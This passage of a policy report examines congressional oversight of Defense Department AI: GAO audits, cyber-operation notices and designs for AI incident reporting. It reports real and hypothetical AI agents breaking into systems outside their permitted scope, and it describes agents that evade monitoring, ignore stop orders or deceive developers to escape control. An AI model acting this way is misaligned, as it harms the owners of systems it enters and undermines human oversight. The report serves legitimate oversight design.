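GAO can publish without the department's comments, and it did so three times in that last period. It would find it much harder to skip a security review because it has no authority of its own to decide what is classified. The department therefore has more power to delay an audit of classified weapons than one of office staffing.

Even without serious delays, audits can take a long time. GAO worked on the responsible AI audit from September 2024 to October 2026, and the answers to its survey were at least 14 months old when it published them. GAO updated the case summaries through March 2026, but AI developers had released several generations of models since the survey, so some of the systems may have changed.

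### What happened to GAO's earlier recommendations

GAO had already made 14 recommendations in three audits of the department's AI work in 2022 and 2023. The table gives GAO's latest published status for each, along with the two recommendations from 2026.

| Audit | Carried out | Partly carried out | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, inventory and collaboration (March 2022) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Buying AI (June 2023) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
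| AI workforce (December 2023) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Responsible AI (October 2026) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The department had carried out six of GAO's first 14 recommendations, all six from the 2022 audit. Five were for plans, procedures or guidance, and the other was for guidance and a timeline for common AI terms. GAO could count them as done once the department produced suitable documents, whether or not anyone's conduct had changed.

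GAO can close a recommendation before the agency has fully fixed the problem. In September 2023, the department issued a memo on AI vocabulary in response to GAO's recommendation on terms, which GAO then closed. But when GAO followed up on its workforce audit, it found that the department's plans still used inconsistent terms for the people who work on AI.

GAO also counted some recommendations as carried out when someone else had prompted the change or when what the recommendation covered no longer existed. It had recommended a roadmap for the AI inventory, and the department produced one after the White House budget office requested a plan for tracking AI investments. GAO had also recommended a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The department later abandoned the platform, and GAO accepted its replacements as meeting the recommendation.

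The open recommendations would require more lasting work. In 2023 GAO asked the department to write guidance on buying AI, and then asked the Army, Navy and Air Force to write their own versions. All agreed, but the services have been waiting for the department to issue its guidance first. GAO had also found that the department could not identify who belonged to its AI workforce. Officials planned to label AI jobs in their personnel systems by September 2026 but said they needed more money to carry out the recommendation fully. As of September 2025, they had not sent GAO any further updates.

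The DoD Office of Inspector General found similar problems. It reported in November 2024 that the CDAO was overdue in producing a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy, and that the lack of policy had caused confusion with the chief information officer. A month later the department issued an implementation plan describing how the CDAO would manage AI across DoD components. The plan may have been nearly finished before the report came out, so the timing is only weak evidence that the evaluation made a difference.

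Counting recommendations can also understate an audit's effect, because officials may fix a problem before GAO publishes anything. The responsible AI council started meeting again in August 2025, the same month that GAO finished surveying the components. Officials may have revived it because auditors were asking about it, because other work had eased, or because of the move to a new Under Secretary. If the audit was the reason, it constrained the department more than a year before GAO made its recommendations.

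No public evidence shows that any of these audits stopped the department from deploying an AI system. The clearest change GAO attributes to its own work is the vocabulary memo.

### Yearly audits of the F-35

The F-35 fighter has had far more scrutiny than any military AI program. The fiscal 2022 NDAA requires GAO to review every year how the military maintains the aircraft, in addition to GAO's reviews of the program's development. As of March 2026, the Defense Department had carried out 14 of GAO's recommendations on maintaining and operating the F-35, but not another 32.

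The aircraft became less reliable over the same years. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the share of time that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 percent, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials partly blamed new jets that could not fly their missions because their software was late. These declines suggest that yearly audits are not enough to fix a program. However, GAO does not repair aircraft or write their software, and the rates might have fallen further without its reviews.

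The reviews give Congress a consistent record of the decline, which the program's managers might not have volunteered. Legislators still have to act on it, and the department has to follow through. In 2023 Congress ordered the department to manage a major F-35 upgrade as a separate subprogram, because the size of the program had hidden the upgrade's rising costs and delays. When GAO reviewed the program in 2025, the department had not finished separating the upgrade, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Government Accountability Office warns Lockheed Martin's F-35 Block 4 upgrades face delays*.

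### Why GAO wants Congress to order the department to act

GAO cannot make an agency follow its recommendations, so in the October 2026 audit it asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. The audit also found that the council has no written duties, more than four years after GAO first recommended that the department define who does what on AI. It found a shortage of responsible AI staff as well, almost three years after GAO warned that the department could not forecast its AI workforce needs.

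In 2022 the department agreed with GAO that it should define those roles, which avoided an argument but did not commit it to a deadline. In September 2024 officials expected to issue a charter for the CDAO by October, followed by a directive on each component's duties. They issued the charter in November 2024, but not the directive. The CDAO then moved to a new part of the department, so officials had to revise the charter too. In August 2026 they expected to finish both documents by April 2027.

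An order in a statute would be binding, and Congress could attach a deadline or a funding limit to it. Such an order would probably work better for getting the directive written than for getting AI workers identified. Officials can write a directive with their current staff, but they say they need more money to identify AI workers properly, and only Congress can provide that money. They would also need permission to fill the vacant responsible AI posts while the department is restructuring the office.

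The audit came too late to shape the House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, but negotiators could still add GAO's proposal to the final text. Otherwise the proposal will probably have to wait for the fiscal 2028 act, and the department may have reorganized its AI offices again by then.

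## Report designs that would show legislators the risks of advanced AI

To judge the risks of an AI system that an agency has deployed, a legislator would need to know:

- where the system runs, and what it may do there without a person's approval
- which tests it passed or failed, and who ran them
- which safeguards officials waived, and for how long
- what has gone wrong since the agency began using it
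- what has changed since officials approved it

A system's permissions matter as much as the model inside it. An agency could use the same model to summarize memos, where a mistake wastes a reader's time, and to manage servers, where it could mistakenly delete files or access another organization's computers. The facts in a report also depend on each other. For example, a good test result from January is weak evidence about a system whose supplier replaced the model in March.

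Current requirements cover only parts of this list. Section 1061 covers waivers for weapons, and Section 1533 will produce tests of widely used systems. None of the main AI requirements covers failures or changes after approval.

### Covering systems by what they do

The reports on Directive 3000.09 leave out Maven because it is not a weapon. Congress could instead require reports on AI systems based on what they do. For example, a requirement could cover any AI that recommends targets for the use of force, or that can act on a network or device without a person approving each step. That would include Maven and an AI agent that manages servers, however few people used them.

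In June 2026, U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), which would set design rules for weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritize or engage targets. The bill exempts cyber capabilities, systems that are not weapons, and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so its design rules might not cover Maven.

The exemptions do not cover the bill's reporting section. Every six months, the Secretary of Defense would have to send after-action reports on "significant operational use" of any AI the department uses. On that wording, Congress would hear about Maven and AI agents in cyber operations, even though most of the bill's other rules would not apply to them. This is sensible because Congress may want to know about a technology before it is ready to regulate it. But the bill does not define "significant", and it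 also asks for "exemplary use cases", which invites the department to lead with its successes.

A definition based on function is not enough by itself. California used one for its inventory of high-risk systems, but state agencies classified their own systems and reported that none were high-risk.

### How 48-hour notices of cyber operations have worked

The closest working model for AI incident notices is the reporting Congress requires on military operations. In 2013 Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to report certain kill-or-capture missions "promptly". It later added a 48-hour deadline, and the fiscal 2018 NDAA applied the same deadline to sensitive cyber operations, according to *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* (Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues, 2021).

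The cyber rule is Section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The Secretary must send the defense committees a written notice within 48 hours after an operation that meets these conditions:

- the US armed forces carry it out, whether for attack or defense
- they intend it to affect a foreign terrorist organization, or a country with which the United States is not in acknowledged hostilities
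- officials judge that it has a medium or high risk of consequences such as political retaliation, unwanted detection or side effects, or the Secretary decides to include it anyway

Covert actions are exempt, as are training exercises to which every affected country has agreed. The Secretary must also tell the committees at least 14 days before changing the procedures for these notices. By contrast, a briefing on a change to Directive 3000.09 can come 30 days after the change.

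The committees have had to keep adjusting the rule. In 2019 a House subcommittee complained that the department's definition and threshold for these notices were "not aligned with the intent of the committee", according to FCW's *House committee pushes for a window into cyberwar* (2019). Congress then removed some limits on which defensive operations counted, but also added the requirement of a medium or high risk. In *Military Cyber Operations*, Chesney (2019) speculated that notices of trivial operations might have been taking up time the military and Congress needed for important ones. He also warned that officials would have some room to decide what counted as low risk.

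Committees can also receive written notices that contain too little detail. Task & Purpose's *Congress To Pentagon* quotes a committee report that called recent notices of kill-or-capture missions and similar operations "untimely and insufficiently detailed". The committee told the Defense Department to stop withholding notices from staff with the right clearances.

Outsiders cannot calculate how many operations the military failed to report, because the notices are classified. The evidence consists mostly of committees' complaints and interviews with their staff. Still, a committee that finds the notices lacking in detail must have read some of them, and no one can show even that for many mandated reports. Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues describe the system for special operations, which was the model for the cyber rule, as complex but relatively robust.

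Their main criticism is that only a few committees get the information. One former staff member recalled working on a large aid package for Pakistan while committee members knew nothing of the US drone program there. An AI incident could cause a similar problem if it affected a foreign government or a civilian agency. The HALO Act would send its reports to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees, but not to the appropriations committees, which control funding.

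### Secrecy

The executive branch often argues that prompt notice could endanger operations. In July 2019 the White House objected to a House proposal to require notice within 15 days whenever leaders delegated certain cyber authorities, saying it could hinder operations and violate the president's right to withhold privileged information, according to i360Gov's *White House objects to new cyber proposal from Congress*.

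Secrecy is a good reason to limit who receives a notice but a weaker reason to send none, since committees already receive classified notices of cyber operations. Disclosure can also help the executive by reassuring legislators. MeriTalk reported that Congress waited more than 17 months to see the 2018 memorandum on approving offensive cyber operations. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place.

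Congress could give AI notices the form it chose for notices of waivers of Directive 3000.09. Those notices must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. An AI notice could also mark each field that officials had moved to the annex, so that readers without access would know what kind of information was missing.

### Triggers that officials cannot easily adjust

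If committees asked for notice of every problem, they would receive more notices than they could read. The Defense Department recorded more than 12,000 cyber incidents from 2015 through 2021, according to GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022). If each one had required a notice to Congress, the committees would have received about 33 a week.

A risk threshold reduces the number, but an official who wants to avoid a notice can grade a medium risk as low. Triggers based on observable events leave less room for this. An agency could have to notify Congress when an AI system:

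- enters a network or uses an account that its written permissions do not cover
- keeps acting after an operator tells it to stop
- disables or evades monitoring
- contributes to a death, an injury or serious damage

Officials could still argue about what the system had permission to do, so the agency would need to write down the limits before deployment.

Congress could also ask for a quarterly total of incidents that fell below the threshold and have auditors check a random sample. Suppose an agency graded 200 incidents as minor, but 20 of them should have led to a notice. A random sample of 20 would have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one misgraded incident, so auditors could make misgrading risky without examining every minor incident.

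### Totals, "none" entries and permanent numbers

Quarterly totals would also resolve an ambiguity in event-triggered notices, where the lack of a notice can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported an incident. Each office would have to state how many covered systems it runs, how many incidents it recorded and how many notices it sent, writing "none" for any total that is zero.

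California's experience shows that a "none" entry can be wrong. Even so, such an entry is more useful than a missing report, because it gives auditors a specific statement to test and Congress an official to question. An office that runs 50 AI agents and reports no incidents for two years should be among the first that auditors visit.

Each reporting requirement should also have a permanent number, which Congress could assign when it creates the requirement and keep through every amendment. Agencies and analysts now rely on legal citations, which may no longer match after an amendment. Agencies would print the number on each report and use it in their tracking systems. This would make missing yearly and quarterly reports much easier to find, though it would not reveal an incident that officials had hidden.

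### Using existing records instead of writing new ones

Staff have less room to leave things out, and less work to do, when a report's facts come directly from test results, network logs and incident records than when they write it from scratch. But this works only if the records are reliable. GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department's system for cyber incidents often contained incomplete information. The department also could not always show that it had told its leaders about critical incidents, partly because it had not made any organization responsible for proper reporting.

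The department has fixed some of these problems. Officials used to tell people about leaks of their personal data orally or by email, often without keeping a record. In 2023 the department launched a system that stores a copy of each notice, and GAO counted its recommendation to document these notices as carried out. GAO lists two other recommendations as only partly carried out, one on making incident reports visible across the department and one on procedures for critical incidents.

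Congress is considering similar systems for AI. A House Armed Services Committee print of the fiscal 2027 NDAA includes a program to report, track, analyze and remediate AI incidents in the Defense Department. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls the program the first of its kind and notes that it provides for protected disclosures but is vague on other details. MeriTalk reports that the committee approved the bill with the program included. The HALO Act would instead have the independent weapons-testing office keep a central repository of failures and unintended behavior in weapons. That office would need more people after its recent staff cuts.

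Either system would help Congress only if the records, or notices based on them, reached its committees. A duty to report could make the records less complete, because an official who must report every incident has a reason to record fewer. Automatic logs make incidents harder to leave out, if the team running an AI agent cannot switch the logs off. Protection for staff who report problems also helps, and the HALO Act would require procedures for anonymous complaints. Auditors could then compare the logs and complaints with the incidents the office recorded.

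### Who signs a notice and who can change it

A named official should sign each notice so that a committee knows whom to question. If an operation leaks and officials first tell the committees orally, Section 395 already requires them to follow up within 48 hours with a written notice signed by the Secretary or a designee. Congress added the signature requirement in 2019.

Senior officials often sign documents that other people wrote, so their signatures do not prove they checked the facts. For an AI incident, the official who runs the system could sign the account of what happened, and an independent tester could add a comment that the official could not remove.

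White House clearance would be hard to fit into a three-day deadline. Richardson describes laws that limit such review without banning it. Under one, the White House budget office may review a report on nursing programs but "may not revise the report or delay its submission". Other agencies could similarly comment on an AI notice after Congress had received it.

Reports that bypass clearance have sometimes given Congress a view that differs from the President's. For example, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, once asked Congress for $31 million more than its previous budget of about $250 million, while the President had proposed keeping its funding flat. The Congressional Research Service explained the difference to members, who would otherwise have been less likely to notice it. The case does not show that this information changed the agency's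 budget, and Richardson calls his examples anecdotal. In the early 1970s, senators proposed that every agency send its original budget request to Congress as well as to the President, but the proposal did not become law.

### Outside checks and automatic consequences

Congress can order an outside check in the same provision that orders a report. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 aviation law that required a strategy for transportation security inspectors. The strategy had to go to GAO and the committees, and GAO had 180 days to review it. For AI notices, the law could also require the agency to preserve the logs and give GAO access on the day it sends the notice. Otherwise GAO could wait many months for the records, as it has in some audits of sensitive military subjects.

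Penalties for failing to report are harder to design. If officials hide an incident, nobody outside the agency knows that a notice is overdue. In 2016 the House intelligence committee tried to solve this by tying money to overall compliance with intelligence notification rules. Its bill would have withheld $20 million until the Defense Department certified that it was complying, according to The Cipher Brief's *Forewarned is Forearmed*. But the department would have judged its own compliance.

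Congress could require that an office's AI agents lose permission to act alone if the office misses the fixed due date for its quarterly totals. The agents could then only make recommendations until the totals arrived. This would be less drastic than shutting them down, but it could still weaken a network's defenses during an attack, so the law would need a short emergency waiver with its own notice requirement.

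The HALO Act has a stronger default. After the act took effect, the Secretary would have 180 days to review the covered weapons already in use, and would then have to "immediately cease all use" of any that did not clearly comply. As with the Nunn-McCurdy law on weapons costs, the program would stop unless an official vouched for it. But under the same section, the department would have to give any justification for "continued use" while it fixes the problem. Another section requires lists of noncompliant systems that remain in the field. Officials could cite these clauses to argue that a written justification is enough to keep using a weapon. Congress could resolve this by specifying who may allow continued use, and for how long.

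Finally, a reporting requirement should have an end date, so that agencies do not keep producing reports that nobody needs. But a useful report could then lapse while Congress is busy with other things. GAO could review the requirement a year before it expires and tell the committees how they had used the notices, what the notices had cost and what they had missed. Basumallik and colleagues suggest an initial term of one to two years for any detailed rules on autonomous weapons that Congress writes into law. A reporting requirement probably needs longer, since it may take that long just to collect enough notices to judge it.

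### California's rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires reports from companies instead of agencies. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Legislators could easily overlook this risk because the developer may never have released the models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

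Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

The law took effect in January 2026, and there is little public evidence of how well it works. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency office's yearly incident reports, which will omit companies' names, start in 2027. An obvious weakness of the law's design is that each developer assesses its own risks and summarizes the results.

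The thresholds are also high. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Critical incidents are mainly deaths, injuries and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. If a model openly broke into a company's network and injured nobody, the break-in might not qualify. Congress could copy the regular summaries of internal use, but it would need lower thresholds for the government's AI agents.

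### Which designs have evidence behind them

| Design | Failure it answers | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Scope set by function | Important tools fall outside the word "weapon" | Plausible only; California's version produced an empty inventory |
| Notice after an event | Congress learns too late to respond | Some, from the 48-hour notices |
| Totals and "none" entries | No report can mean no incident or no reporting | Plausible only |
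| Records taken from existing systems | Staff leave out or misstate facts | A little, from the department's data-breach notices |
| Permanent number | Nobody can match reports with requirements | Good evidence of the problem, but no test of the solution |
| Named sign-off | No official answers for gaps | Mixed; signed statements can still be wrong |
| Limits on clearance | Other officials change or delay the facts | A few cases |
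| Outside verification | Agencies check their own work | Good evidence that auditors find gaps; less that agencies fix them |
| Automatic consequence | Nothing happens after a bad or missing report | Some, from weapons costs, but the effect is limited |
| End date with review | Useless reports continue and useful ones lapse | Plausible only |

The evidence is strongest for notices after events and for outside verification, so Congress has good reason to start with those. The permanent number is untested, but it is inexpensive and would do little harm if it failed. An automatic loss of permissions is worth testing on a small scale first, because a mistake could interrupt important work.

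### One incident under three deadlines

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real.

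Suppose something similar happens in a Defense Department network. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, March 2, 2027, an AI agent that is supposed to probe an isolated test network finds a working connection to a contractor. It uses a password from the test network to enter the contractor's live system and copies some files. Staff notice at 10 a.m. on Friday, March 5, and stop it 40 minutes later. On March 24, investigators discover that the agent also entered two other systems. They trace the failure to a February 12 software update that removed a check on where the agent could go.

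| Deadline | When Congress would learn | What the notice or report could contain | What Congress could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours after detection | By 10 a.m. on Monday, March 8 | An agent entered one contractor's system and copied files; the cause is unknown | Ask whether other agents have the same connection |
| 30 days after detection | By Sunday, April 4 | The agent entered three systems after an update removed a check | Ask why nobody tested the update |
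| Yearly report | By Friday, December 31 | The department recorded 14 incidents, five of them after updates | Change the rules on retesting |

With only a yearly report, Congress might not learn of the incident until 301 days after staff detected it. The other agents could keep running with the same fault for much of that time. But the yearly report could show that updates often cause trouble, which neither notice about a single incident could show. A good requirement would therefore combine an early notice, a fuller update at 30 days and yearly totals.

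The law must also specify when the reporting period starts. Section 395 counts from the operation, which is reasonable because the military knows when it carries one out. If the 72 hours in this example ran from the break-in, the deadline would be 2 p.m. on March 5, four hours after staff noticed it. If they ran from the end of the investigation, officials could postpone the notice by continuing to investigate. Detection is a better starting point, and the logs would show when the first alert appeared.

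An early notice will sometimes be wrong. On March 8 the department would have reported one affected system, when there were three. Congress should expect corrections and not punish officials for honest mistakes. Otherwise, officials will wait to report until they are certain.

Section 395 would not apply to this incident, because nobody intended a cyber operation against a foreign target. The HALO Act might require officials to include it in a six-monthly report, but they could argue that a security test was not "significant operational use".

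### A one-page notice

The first notice could have the following fields, with entries based on what staff would know by March 8.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Permanent number of the requirement; incident number; first notice |
| Times | Began March 2, 2 p.m.; detected March 5, 10 a.m.; stopped March 5, 10:40 a.m. |
| System | Name, model and version, supplier, network, number of copies running |
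| Permissions | May probe the test network without approval; may not enter any other network |
| What happened | Used a password to enter a contractor's live system and copied files |
| Harm | No known injuries; staff are checking what the files contain |
| Not yet known | Why the agent left the test network; whether it entered other systems |
| Tests | Passed a test of its limits on January 20; no test since |
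| Waivers | None |
| Changes since approval | Software update on February 12 |
| Action taken | Staff stopped every copy and are checking similar agents |
| Records | Location of the preserved logs; GAO has access |
| Sign-off | Official in charge of the system; independent tester's comment |
| Classified annex | Contractor's name |
| Next update | April 4, 2027 |

An agency could fill in the details of the system, permissions, tests, waivers and changes before any incident and keep them up to date, so staff would then need to write only about the incident itself. If each notice took ten hours and an agency sent 60 a year, that would take 600 hours, as long as three of the yearly reports that Emil Michael said took 200 hours each.

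The form also puts related facts next to each other. On March 8, an aide with no technical training could see that the agency had last tested the agent in January, changed it in February and lost control of it in March. The aide could ask why nobody had tested it again after the February update, even though nobody would yet know that the update had caused the break-in.
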